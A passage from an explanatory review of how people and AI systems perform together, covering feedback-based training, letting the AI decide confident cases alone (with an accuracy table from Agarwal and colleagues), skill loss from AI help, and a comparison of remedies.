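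The evidence for this is still thin. None of the 74 studies varied only feedback, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The +0.30 figure rests on 24 results, and its range includes zero. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Until then, their finding is a good reason to try practice with feedback, but it doesn't prove that such practice works.

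An employer could set up such practice with old cases whose answers are known. Campagner and colleagues similarly recommend showing people examples of the AI's errors and staging disagreements with it. Ordinary users rarely get this kind of feedback, and someone who follows bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years.

### Letting one side decide alone

Many of the losses when people and AI work together come from the collaboration itself, so one remedy is to have them collaborate less. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2025) argues in *When Humans Add Negative Value* that companies should stop keeping a "human in the loop", or do so far less, especially for analytical tasks. The average results in Vaccaro and colleagues' review support him where the AI is better at the task than the person, but not where the person is better.

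Agarwal and colleagues tested a less sweeping version in their second experiment. Their system decided the statements on which GPT-4o was confident and left the rest to people. If the AI puts the chance that a statement is true at *x*, its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The system should decide alone when that chance is higher than people's accuracy on such statements. At *x* = 0.9, the AI is right 90% of the time, and people did worse because they sometimes overruled it. At *x* = 0.5, the AI is right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. The system therefore left people the statements that the AI rated between 0.33 and 0.69.

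| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **People decide everything, without AI** | 68.9% |
| **People decide everything and see the AI's estimate** | 72.3% |
| **AI decides everything** | 73.3% |
| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without help** | 74.7% |
| **AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate** | 74.9% |

Dividing the work instead of sharing it improved results by 2.6 points and cut the time people spent by 55%. These gains came only from changing how the work was arranged, with the same people and the same model. Once the confident cases were removed, showing people the AI's estimate made no clear difference.

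The arrangement needs a model whose confidence matches its accuracy, a question with a fixed set of answers, and enough past cases to set the limits. The question must also be complete, because a model can confidently diagnose a pulled muscle when nobody has mentioned the swelling. The system, rather than the user, also has to do the sorting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who could hand over questions before seeing the AI's answer, and found that they relied on AI too little when it was right and too much when it misled them.

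Relying on AI can weaken people's own skills even when it raises accuracy. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an assistant that would give them the solution if they typed "answer?". On later problems without AI, those who had used it did worse and gave up more readily. Similarly, if a company automates the easy cases, its staff may be unable to do the hard ones after a few years. Automation also leaves nobody to catch a confident mistake. And a person refused a loan may reasonably want someone to look at the decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, people would keep only 14% of the statements and add just 0.4 points to what the model achieves alone. Once people add so little, the reasons for involving them have little to do with accuracy.

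### Comparing the remedies

No experiment has tested these remedies against one another, and their effects come in different units:

| | Best evidence from people | When the model changes | People who never train | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model asks better questions** | Closer images in less time (Pranav M R and colleagues) | Developer must test again | Reached | Provider, plus users' time to answer |
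| **Interface makes people think first** | Less overreliance in some tasks, none in others (*AI Watchdog*) | Design can stay | Reached, if they tolerate it | Mostly users, in time and annoyance |
| **User training** | Less persuasion (Fan and colleagues), no gain in accuracy (Koyuturk and colleagues) | Habits may last, knowledge of particular errors may not | Not reached | Users, schools or employers |
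| **AI decides some cases alone** | 2.6 points more accurate, 55% less time (Agarwal and colleagues) | Someone must reset the limits | Reached | The organisation, plus anyone harmed by an unchecked mistake |

The entries on model changes are based mostly on reasoning, because researchers have hardly studied whether gains last when a model is replaced. A doctor who learns that one model overlooks small fractures may wrongly distrust a successor that finds them. The habit of opening a source before relying on it should stay useful longer.

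For a chatbot that anyone can use, the number of users an improvement reaches matters most, which favours work on the model and the interface. Training suits a hospital or a law firm, which can require it, supply practice cases and repeat it when the software changes. Dividing cases between people and the AI suits large numbers of similar decisions whose answers somebody can check.

The number of failures each cause produces is a poor guide to where effort should go. Suppose that 1,000 people get wrong advice about a sore calf. In 700 cases the user didn't mention the swelling, and in 300 the model went wrong although it had all the facts (these numbers are invented). A course on describing symptoms would prevent half of the omissions among people who take it, but if only 2% of users do, it prevents just seven failures. A chatbot that asks about swelling would prevent half of the omissions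 among all users, or 350. Changing the model is therefore by far the better remedy, even though most of the failures began with what users wrote. Conversely, invented precedents are the model's errors, but a law firm that buys its chatbot from another company can't retrain the model. The firm can instead require its lawyers to open every case they cite.
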